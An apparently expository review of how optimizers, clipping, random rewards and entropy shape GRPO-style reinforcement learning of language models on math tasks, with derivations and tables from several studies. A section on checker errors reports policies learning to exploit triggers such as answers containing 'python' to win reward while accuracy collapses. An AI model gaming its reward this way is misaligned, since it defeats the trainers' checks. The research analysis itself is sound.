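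### How much of Adam's movement the reward needs

Mukherjee and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, which has no momentum and does not divide by √v̂, and raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 to compensate. After GRPO training on mathematics, the two optimizers produced similar average scores over six benchmarks.

| Model and answer limit | AdamW | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
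| Qwen3-8B, 3K tokens | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K tokens | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3K tokens | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8K tokens | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3K tokens | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8K tokens | 27.6 | 29.6 |

In Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights by more than 0.00001, while plain gradient descent changed 0.01%. Adding momentum to plain gradient descent left that share at 0.01%, but dividing by √v̂ without momentum raised it to 13.5%. The division therefore seems responsible for the larger share, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that it enlarges tiny updates that rounding would otherwise erase. Most of the weights that AdamW changed evidently did not need to change for the scores to improve.

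Plain gradient descent should also slow down as rewards run out, but these experiments do not test that. The longest run, at 500 steps, used tasks that automatically got harder as the policy improved, which kept the reward informative.

Mukherjee and colleagues began to doubt momentum after comparing its direction with that of the next gradient. At step 50, the cosine between them was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, meaning they pointed nearly the same way, and −0.007 in GRPO, meaning they were almost unrelated. They attribute the difference to the changing policy, which makes old gradients out of date.

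Noise would also give a cosine near zero, even with a steady push underneath it. A push one thirtieth the size of the noise in each gradient would match the noise's total movement after about 900 steps, yet the expected cosine would be only about 0.005. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution, which is that the noisiest weights dominate the cosine of the raw gradient, but Adam rescales each weight separately. Weights with small, consistent gradients can therefore move steadily while barely affecting the cosine.

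Wang, Shan and colleagues argue that momentum helps in RLVR but that sampling noise hides the gain at the usual β₁. With a larger β₁, the mean validation accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B rose by nearly 2 percentage points, which suggests that successive gradients have something useful in common.

Muon, an optimizer that has done well in pretraining, equalizes updates more aggressively than Adam. It splits the momentum of each weight matrix into perpendicular directions and sets the strength of each to about 1, so a direction that was 100 times weaker than the strongest ends up about as strong. If the useful signal lies in a few strong directions and noise fills the many weak ones, most of the update becomes noise.

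Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems and found that gradients had a lower signal-to-noise ratio in GRPO than in supervised fine-tuning throughout the run. GRPO steadily raised accuracy on MATH-500 with AdamW, but with Muon accuracy fell from the start and ended near zero. Their alternative, Pion, keeps the strongest directions in each update at a scale of 1 and pushes the weak ones toward 0, and it outperformed AdamW. This fits their explanation that Muon amplifies noise, although Pion also updates each attention head separately, which could account for part of the improvement. Accuracy with Muon fell while the model still had plenty to learn, so an optimizer can amplify noise destructively well before the reward is exhausted.

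### A random walk on a flat reward

For one training method, theory predicts the size of the random movement exactly. Evolution strategies train a model without computing gradients. At each step the method makes N copies of the model, adds random noise εᵢ to all the weights of each copy, and measures each copy's reward. It subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation to get a score Zᵢ, then updates the weights θ:

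θ ← θ + (α/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here α is the step size, and each εᵢ contains an independent standard normal number for every weight. (The method multiplies this noise by a small constant before adding it to the weights.)

Suppose the reward is flat, so that the copies' rewards differ only through measurement error. The scores are then unrelated to the noise that produced the copies, but normalization still makes their squares add up to N. For a single weight, Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ therefore has variance N, and the update has variance (α/N)² × N = α²/N. Adding this over d weights and T independent steps gives the expected squared distance from the starting point:

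E‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α² d T / N

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) derived this law in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* and tested it on Qwen3-4B. They trained the model on four tasks in sequence, with α = 0.00075 and N = 30, and compared it with a model trained by GRPO. For a model with about 4.02 billion weights, the law predicts that the squared distance grows by 75.4 per step.

| After training on | Steps of evolution strategies | Predicted distance | Measured distance | Distance under GRPO |
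|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

Nearly all the movement in the weights was what a flat reward would have produced, even though the reward was not flat and evolution strategies raised accuracy on Countdown from about 20% to 75%. The useful part of the update occupied so few of the four billion dimensions that it hardly affected the total movement.

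The random part still changed the model's behaviour. Hoy and colleagues measured the KL divergence that each stage of training caused on the other three tasks. On average, it was 53% of the divergence on the trained task for evolution strategies and 23% for GRPO, though the figure for evolution strategies varied widely across three runs. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Distance in weights also predicts the total change in behaviour poorly. After all four tasks, the divergence from the original model on Countdown was 0.55 for evolution strategies and 0.44 for GRPO, even though their distances differed 94-fold.

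The law does not carry over to GRPO, because the noise has a different source. Evolution strategies add noise to every weight, including in directions that don't affect the answers. GRPO's noise comes from which answers the policy samples, and it reaches the weights through ∇ log π. A direction that changes no answer's probability has no gradient, so GRPO does not move along it. Sampling noise can still move the policy in directions that change its answers without changing their reward. Hoy and colleagues' theory does not cover that movement, because it models GRPO as noiseless gradient descent.

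They also report that GRPO's movement levelled off within about 50 of its 79 steps, and contrast this with the steady growth of a random walk. But the learning rate in their GRPO recipe fell linearly, and on that schedule a random walk would also reach about 95% of its final squared distance by step 50. The size of the movement is more informative than its levelling off. If noise had moved every weight at Adam's usual rate, the squared distance would have reached about 11, but it peaked at 1.12. Adam's epsilon and rounding may account for some of the shortfall.

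### Collapse times that fit a steady push

A steady push and accumulated noise respond differently to the learning rate, so the point at which training fails can distinguish them. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) assume that a run collapses once its weights have moved some critical distance D, and they calculate the number of sampled answers, N_fail, that the run uses before it collapses.

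Let each optimizer step use b answers. Noise dominates the gradient, so Adam makes every step about η long whatever the value of b. A larger batch averages away more noise, so the steady part of each step is proportional to η√b. After k steps it has moved the weights by an amount proportional to kη√b, while noise has moved them about √k η. Setting each distance equal to D, and multiplying the number of steps by b, gives

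steady push: N_fail = C √b / η

accumulated noise: N_fail = D² b / η²

where C depends on D and on the ratio of noise to signal. Halving the learning rate would double the number of answers before failure under a steady push, and quadruple it under accumulated noise.

Li, Quan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO in 21 runs without clipping, a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. They varied b by a factor of 32 and the learning rate by a factor of nearly six. A run counted as failed when accuracy fell below half its previous best or, if that never happened, when the gradient's size jumped and stayed high. Eighteen runs failed.

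In one comparison, runs that sampled 4,096 answers between policy refreshes failed after 56 to 80 optimizer steps, while a run that sampled 512 failed after 648. All had used between 30,000 and 50,000 answers by then. This rules out a fixed limit on the number of steps, but it can't distinguish the two laws. The learning rate was scaled with the square root of the batch size, and both laws predict the same number of answers in that case. Distinguishing them requires measuring the effect of the learning rate.

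The researchers fitted the failure point, N_fail, to a power of 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The exponent should be 1 if a steady push causes the failure and 2 if accumulated noise does. The fitted exponent was 0.64 (90% interval 0.29–0.96) for the 18 runs that failed and 0.72 (0.32–1.04) when the fit included the three that did not. These exponents imply that halving the learning rate delayed failure by a factor of about 1.6. A statistical test rejected the noise law (p < 0.0001) but not the steady-push law (p ≈ 0.3). The steady-push law predicted the failure point to within a factor of 1.5 in 14 of the 18 failed runs.

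Individual runs varied considerably. With 4,096 answers per refresh and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one run failed after about 30,000 answers and later recovered, while another had not failed after 147,000. The evidence comes from the pattern across runs, and all the runs in this fit used the same model and mathematics data.

Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in asynchronous GRPO, where the policy trains on answers from an older copy of itself. Among runs that collapsed, the number of steps before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, η. They mainly tested Llama models with one and three billion parameters, and also ran experiments on Qwen3-8B. Their explanation is that the outdated answers bias each update in a way that can reinforce the policy's recent movement, so a small initial push can sustain itself.

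The steady push in *Two Clocks* is harder to observe directly. At saved checkpoints, the squared size of the averaged gradient was within 4% of what pure noise would give, so the researchers could not distinguish a signal from the noise. They estimate that a batch would need more than 60,000 answers for the signal to be as large as the noise. Because steady steps add up while random ones partly cancel, the push would also need at least 60,000 answers over the course of training to move the weights as far as the noise does. The runs in the comparison failed before that, at 30,000 to 50,000 answers.

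When these runs collapsed, noise had probably moved the weights further in total than the push had. Li, Quan and colleagues' account still works if collapse depends on how far the weights move in one particular direction. Noise moves them only a little in each of a vast number of directions, while the push accumulates in one. This plausibly explains why most random movement would be harmless, but the team inferred it from failure times and did not identify the harmful direction.

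These results are evidence against the idea that noise alone makes long runs collapse, but they are weaker evidence about a policy whose reward is exhausted. The surviving runs in *Two Clocks* typically solved only about a quarter of the held-out problems, so their rewards could still distinguish good answers from bad, and the steady push included ordinary learning. If informative differences in reward disappear, so does the push from ordinary learning. What remains could be mostly noise, or a push from another source, such as a checker that always rejects fractions or a penalty on length. A direct test would take a policy that has already solved its training problems and continue training it at several learning rates. If halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed for a given change, a steady push would be the more likely cause. If it quadrupled the number, noise would be more likely.

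## What training on random rewards does to a model

Researchers have created a controlled version of an exhausted reward signal by replacing the checker with random rewards. Each rollout gets a 1 or 0 regardless of its answer, so the rewards contain no information about quality. If repeated runs still change the model in a consistent way, the cause must be the training algorithm, the way it samples answers, or tendencies the model already had.

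Rewards assigned by coin flip still produce updates, but they carry no information about which answers are correct. All the rewards in a group of 16 agree only once in 32,768 groups, so nearly every group produces full-sized advantages. Training is as likely to raise the probability of a given answer as to lower it, so the updates average to zero. This holds even for a strong model whose rewarded answers are mostly correct, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and so penalizes the unrewarded answers, which are also mostly correct. Averaged over many runs, accuracy should stay flat.

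### A gain of 21 points

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized for mathematics, using GRPO without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training, and it rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with rewards assigned by coin flip. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the coin-flip rewards or got worse.

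They also varied the chance of a reward. At 0.001, about one rollout in a batch of 1,024 was rewarded. More than 98% of groups had zero reward variance, and a rollout that was the only one rewarded in its group of 16 got an advantage of +3.87. Accuracy still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points, but nothing changed when the chance was 0. The 0.001 run resembles late training more closely than a run with fair-coin rewards does, because nearly all rewards are equal and the rare exceptions cause large updates.

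Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to invent the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for a little under half of the gain.

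The same habit of writing code can be useless or harmful in other models. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Several of the Llama models wrote no code.

### How much a better prompt achieves

The untrained model could do better than its starting score of 49.4%. When Shao and colleagues tested other prompts, its score varied widely without any training.

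| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 49.4% |
| Untrained, problem labelled "Math Problem:" | 55.8% |
| Untrained, default instruction moved to after the problem | 63.2% |
| Untrained, answer forced to open with a plan to use Python | 64.4% |
| Untrained, irrelevant Latin placeholder text added | 68.8% |
| Trained on coin flips, default prompt | 70.8% |
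| Trained on correct rewards, default prompt | 78.5% |

Training on coin-flip rewards beat the best of these prompts by only 2 points, while training on correct rewards beat it by nearly 10. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same kind of problem more widely when they compared the results reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardized evaluations. They concluded that most of the seven had significantly underreported the accuracy of their starting models. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than its starting model when evaluated properly.

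The low baseline makes the gain weaker evidence of better reasoning. But it does not explain how uninformative rewards changed the weights so that the model no longer needed a better prompt.

### Memorized test problems

The model may also have seen the test problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of them exactly.

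Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. This fits the contamination explanation, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. For instance, habits such as writing code may help less on them.

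Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns text a higher probability. As training continued, Qwen's perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the problems, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated problems by adjusting the strength of certain neurons in its middle layers. The perplexity measurements come from a model trained on deliberately wrong labels. Those labels still depend on the answer, so the measurements are only indirect evidence about random rewards.

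Contamination probably inflated the headline result, but it cannot explain every gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on synthetic word problems with OLMo-2. Yan and colleagues had found no memorization in that model using a test like Wu's. The average gains were much smaller than the best ones, and the final results varied widely between repeated runs.

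### Whether clipping provides a direction

Prompts and memorized answers show how the model could improve, but not why random rewards would move it in that direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. They took eight optimizer steps on each batch of rollouts and set the clipping limits at 20%. A token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20% if its advantage is negative.

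While a token's probability is within 20% of its earlier value, the upward and downward updates cancel on average. Outside that range, clipping removes the updates that would move the probability further away, so the remaining updates tend to bring it back.

Clipping constrains rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping pulled it down, which is impossible, but clipping pulls it up if it falls below 0.68. For a token with a probability of 0.02, clipping pulls it down as soon as it passes 0.024. Over many updates, this should shift probability from rare tokens to common ones.

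In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Accuracy showed no consistent trend in runs that took only one optimizer step per batch, where clipping never applied. But those runs made only an eighth as many updates, which could also explain the result. When they kept all the updates and deleted clipping from the code, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. The original paper left the exact mechanism open. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

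Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found further evidence that the effect of random rewards depends on the algorithm. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, which uses regression to fit the policy to differences in reward. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO favoured whichever was likelier at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot cause this preference by itself, because advantages from coin-flip rewards still average zero after the division. Clipping is therefore the more likely cause, although this comparison did not isolate it.

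In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accuracy. They trained the same model with Shao's settings in different software. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that, at these settings, the unclipped training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that the correction is too small to teach the model anything useful. This does not rule clipping out, because with coin-flip rewards the unclipped signal is noise that averages zero. A steady push one seventeenth its size would match its total effect after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. The runs with and without clipping are better evidence, but individual runs in both studies varied so much that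 the effect of clipping on accuracy remains unsettled.

The two studies' findings are much more consistent on how clipping changes the policy. Shao and colleagues saw token probabilities rise with clipping, and Chen and colleagues saw entropy fall. Clipping seems to concentrate the policy on outputs that were already likely, which helps only if those outputs are good.

### Why random pushes change entropy

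To first order, the change in a policy's entropy depends on the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage. Random rewards make the two independent, so the predicted change is zero. In Chen and colleagues' runs, however, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

The first-order formula leaves out clipping and all terms in η², where η is the size of the policy's step. Chen and colleagues prove that without clipping the expected change in entropy is approximately

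E[ΔH] ≈ −c Φ(π) η²

Here c = (1 − 2^(1−G))/G is a positive constant for a group of G rollouts, and Φ depends on how unevenly the policy spreads its probability. For a policy that chooses between two answers with probabilities β and 1 − β,

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) ln(β/(1 − β))

If the more likely answer has a probability below about 0.824, Φ is positive and entropy falls on average. Above that, Φ is negative and entropy rises.

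A numerical example shows why. Suppose a coin flip moves the log-odds, ln(β/(1 − β)), up or down by 0.5.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Entropy before | After a push up | After a push down | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| 0.824 | 0.465 | 0.356 | 0.574 | 0.465 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.278 | 0.208 |

When two options are equally likely, entropy is at its maximum, so a push towards either one lowers it. When one option has a 95% probability, little entropy remains, so a push towards certainty removes less entropy than the opposite push adds. Random updates therefore tend to create a preference where the model had none and weaken preferences that were already strong.

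For training with clipping, Chen and colleagues derive a separate bound and report that entropy falls under practical settings. Both results assume that training can adjust each answer's probability directly, whereas a language model's answers share parameters. The theory still matches whether entropy rises or falls in their Qwen runs. It also suggests that noise alone would not make a confident policy more certain, so a collapse in entropy late in training would need another cause, such as clipping or a consistent reward.

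Entropy did not reliably predict accuracy, which improved in some runs as entropy rose and in others as it fell. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training with coin-flip rewards. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, it also improved but did not collapse, which suggests that clipping can stabilize training even if it doesn't contribute to accuracy.

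The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems instead of easier ones, its accuracy fluctuated for 20 epochs and improved little. On the same problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily in the early epochs.

### Which models benefit

Chen and colleagues explain these differences by the strength of the model on the training problems. In a group of G answers with n correct, they calculate how much of the upward push that correct answers should receive is lost when coin flips replace the true rewards. Before division by the standard deviation, the expected loss is

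n(G − n)/G

and its variance is a quarter of that. With 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 if eight are correct and 0.94 if fifteen are. Strong models should therefore have smoother training curves.

But n(G − n)/G is also the total push that perfect rewards would have given correct answers, so coin flips remove all of it on average, for weak and strong models alike. The formula is symmetric, so a model with one correct answer in sixteen has the same expected loss as one with fifteen. Chen and colleagues add that, for strong models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. This may explain why strong models train more steadily, but it does not explain why their accuracy should rise.

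Their experiments partly support a link between a model's strength and its gain from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. They take this as evidence that contamination does not explain the gains, since the smaller Qwen model had probably seen the test too. Contamination is evidently not enough to produce a gain, but it could still have contributed to the Llama result, because they report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the distilled model's base and its teacher.

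*Mirage or Method?* likewise links the unusual results to how well a model already fits the task, which it measures by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Mao and colleagues tested the effect of the model separately from the effect of the answers it trains on. They took OLMo-2 at the end of its main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and again after another 5 billion tokens of more selective data. Each version produced a set of answers to synthetic word problems. They then trained each version on each set with identical random rewards, running each of the four combinations 16 times for 500 updates.

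| Source of the answers | Version trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more on average from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers cannot fully explain the gains. The best scores can be misleading. When the later version trained on the earlier one's answers, the run that reached 80.0% accounted for nearly all of the average gain, and the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. When it trained on its own answers, the gain was spread across more runs.

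Mao and colleagues also replaced the problems with random tokens. A version of OLMo-2 from later in the same stage of training started at 20.5% on real test problems. When the training prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem, one of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither prompt contained a problem to solve, so some runs must have strengthened a general way of responding to math prompts. Random updates seem to help when the model is already close to a useful way of responding.

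### From coin flips to late training

A policy late in training has usually made these easy gains already. Shao and colleagues found that nearly every reward they tried barely improved models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues also saw marginal gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen trained further to follow instructions. Uninformative updates late in training are therefore unlikely to add another 21 points. With clipping, they may instead strengthen the policy's most common habits while its score barely changes.

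Real rewards also differ from coin flips because they usually depend on the answer, even when they are wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. For random errors, the key quantity is J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false-pass and false-failure rates. In theory, a policy learns more slowly when J is positive, drifts when J is 0 and collapses when J is negative. A fair coin has a J of 0 because both error rates are one half.

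An ordinary checker is usually far from that point. In one study they reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But the theory is not a guarantee, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still positive.

Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker passed any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the checker passed any answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. Coin-flip experiments cannot reproduce these effects, because in them no feature of an answer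 makes a reward more likely.

Random rewards can still provide a baseline for late training. A trainer could copy a late checkpoint and continue training it twice, once with the real rewards and once with the rewards shuffled within each group. Shuffling keeps the number of mixed groups and the sizes of the advantages the same, but breaks the link between answer and reward. If both runs changed in the same way across several such pairs, the algorithm and the policy's habits would explain the change. If only the runs with real rewards moved consistently in one direction, the rewards would still be influencing the policy, and the trainer would need an independent measure of quality to tell whether the change was an improvement.

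## Loss of entropy and of alternative correct answers

Real rewards usually go to answers that were already likely, which lowers the policy's entropy, often steeply in the first few dozen steps. Random rewards leave entropy unchanged to first order because they don't depend on the answer. Much of the variety lost under real rewards is mistakes, but the rest is correct solutions that the policy gradually stops producing, sometimes long after its accuracy has levelled off.

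### Why entropy falls

For each possible next token v, the model computes a number z(v), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, π(v) = exp z(v) / Σᵤ exp z(u). Differentiating the entropy H = −Σ π(v) log π(v) with respect to one logit gives

∂H/∂z(v) = −π(v) (log π(v) + H)

The average of log π(v) under the policy is −H, so the bracket is positive for tokens whose log-probability is above average and negative for the others. If an update changes every logit by a small amount Δz(v), the change in entropy is

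ΔH ≈ −Σ π(v) (log π(v) + H) Δz(v) = −Cov(log π, Δz)

Entropy therefore falls when an update raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones. Under an idealized rule called the natural policy gradient, each logit changes by the step size η times the token's advantage A(v), so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

A plain policy gradient also multiplies each change by π(v), which gives −η Cov(log π, πA).

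The same formula holds for whole answers if each counts as a single choice. Suppose a policy solves 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 with probability 70%, as 20 × 24 − 3 × 24 with probability 20%, and makes a mistake with probability 10%. The entropy is 0.80. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.9 gives each correct method an advantage of +0.1 and the mistake an advantage of −0.9. The covariance is 0.15, so with η = 0.1 entropy falls by about 0.015. If only the 10% answer were correct, every advantage would change sign and entropy would rise by the same amount.

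*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts tokens into four groups by advantage and probability. The dividing line between low and high probability is exp(−H), which is 45% in the example.

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Entropy collapses when the updates that lower it outweigh those that raise it. This is usually the case, because language models tend to be right more often when they are confident. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports that answers with positive advantages always had higher log-likelihoods than those with negative advantages, which explains how GRPO can lower entropy even though its advantages average zero. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy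 Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), the net change in entropy was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, then approached zero as entropy settled.

Studies differ on how well the formula works in real training. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the covariance exactly matched the measured change in entropy. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found only weak correlations, and Hao and colleagues measured rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08 for the covariance estimate. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) then used the measured change in the logits instead of the advantages. This version correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints,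 with a rank correlation of 0.986.

These results are compatible. The formula in terms of Δz follows from calculus, so it should hold for any small update. The assumption that each logit changes in proportion to its advantage is less secure. Jin and colleagues suspect that AdamW breaks this proportionality by rescaling the gradient. All tokens also share the same parameters, so an update for one token can change the logits of others. Hao and colleagues blame another assumption, that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own estimate, computed token by token from the advantages, reached rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72.

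### An early law relating entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve linked entropy H to the score R on held-out problems:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and data. The score rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a when H = 0. According to a June 2025 summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*, the experiments covered eleven open models from four families. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

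On this account, a policy gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when it has none left to lose. Jin and colleagues tested whether this loss is necessary by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value of 0.37. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, with entropy at 0.31. Ordinary GRPO reached 45.0% with entropy at 0.018. Nearly all the improvement was therefore possible without a collapse in entropy.

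The fit may still describe runs without entropy control, in which both curves flatten as training continues. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a formula with the same form, but only for a particular learning-rate schedule and a fully trained policy whose average reward is 1.

### How equal answers drift apart

Suppose a policy has two correct ways to solve a problem, each with a probability of 40%, and fails 20% of the time. A group of eight rollouts might contain four of the first solution, two of the second and two failures. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. Averaging the resulting updates to the logits over the eight rollouts, with a learning rate of η = 1, raises the first solution's logit by 0.29 and the second's by 0.14, and lowers the failure's by 0.43. After one step, the probabilities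 are 47%, 41% and 12%.

The checker rewarded both solutions equally, and the first became more likely because the policy happened to sample it more often. Under a plain policy gradient, the average update to a correct answer's logit is proportional to that answer's probability, so the 47% solution's lead over the 41% one keeps growing as long as the policy still produces some wrong answers.

If all eight rollouts are correct, GRPO's reward term does nothing, however uneven the mix of solutions. But late in training a single failure is enough. In a group with five solutions of the first kind, two of the second and one failure, the two logits rise by 0.24 and 0.09. The gap is as large as in the earlier example, although the group is nearly perfect. (A KL penalty can break the tie by pulling the policy towards the reference model's mix.)

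In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe two biases towards solutions that were likely before training. The first is in selection, since a likely solution has a better chance of being sampled. A solution with a probability of 30% appears in 94% of groups of eight samples, while one with a probability of 1% appears in only 8%. The second is in reinforcement, where they prove that, with a KL penalty and a complete set of correct answers, each correct answer gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had.

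The second bias cannot narrow the mix of solutions by itself. If solutions at 30% and 10% both grow by half, they end at 45% and 15%, and their ratio is still three to one. In the paper's setting, selection must therefore cause the narrowing.

### Which update rules lock in

Whether chance in sampling makes a policy commit permanently to one answer depends on the update rule. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures this tendency with the committal rate, which is defined by supposing that the policy samples the same answer at every step. The rate is the largest exponent α for which the combined probability of all other answers then shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α after t steps.

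At a committal rate of 1, the probability left for other answers shrinks like 1/t. Its sum over all steps is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the policy is certain to sample another answer eventually. At a higher rate, the sum is finite, and the policy may never sample another answer. Mei and colleagues prove that a policy is certain to converge to the best answer only if the committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior answer. The plain softmax gradient has a rate of exactly 1. The natural gradient and a gradient divided by its own length both have infinite rates, so they can commit permanently to a bad answer.

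The theorems assume one best answer and rewards without noise, but the update formulas also apply when answers tie for best. In the table, two correct answers start at 50% each, both receive a reward of 1 with no baseline, and the step size is 0.5. Each column shows the probability of the first answer.

| Answer sampled | Plain gradient | Natural gradient | Gradient divided by its length |
|---|---|---|---|
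| First | 62% | 73% | 67% |
| First again | 71% | 84% | 80% |
| First again | 76% | 91% | 89% |
| Then second | 60% | 4% | 80% |
| Ten firsts in a row instead | 90.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

On average, the plain gradient does not move the policy toward either answer. When the first answer has a probability of 76%, updates toward it are frequent and small, while updates toward the second are rare and large, and the two balance exactly. The log-odds follow a random walk whose steps shrink as the policy nears certainty, so the policy can stay close to one answer for a long time but always moves away again.

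The natural gradient's updates also balance on average, but its updates on rare answers are very large, so a single sample raises the second answer's probability from 9% to 96%. Dividing the gradient by its length makes every update the same size, so the likelier answer is reinforced more often and its probability steadily increases. With these settings, the chance that the policy repeats its first answer forever is 48% under the natural gradient, 43% under the length-divided gradient, and zero under the plain gradient.

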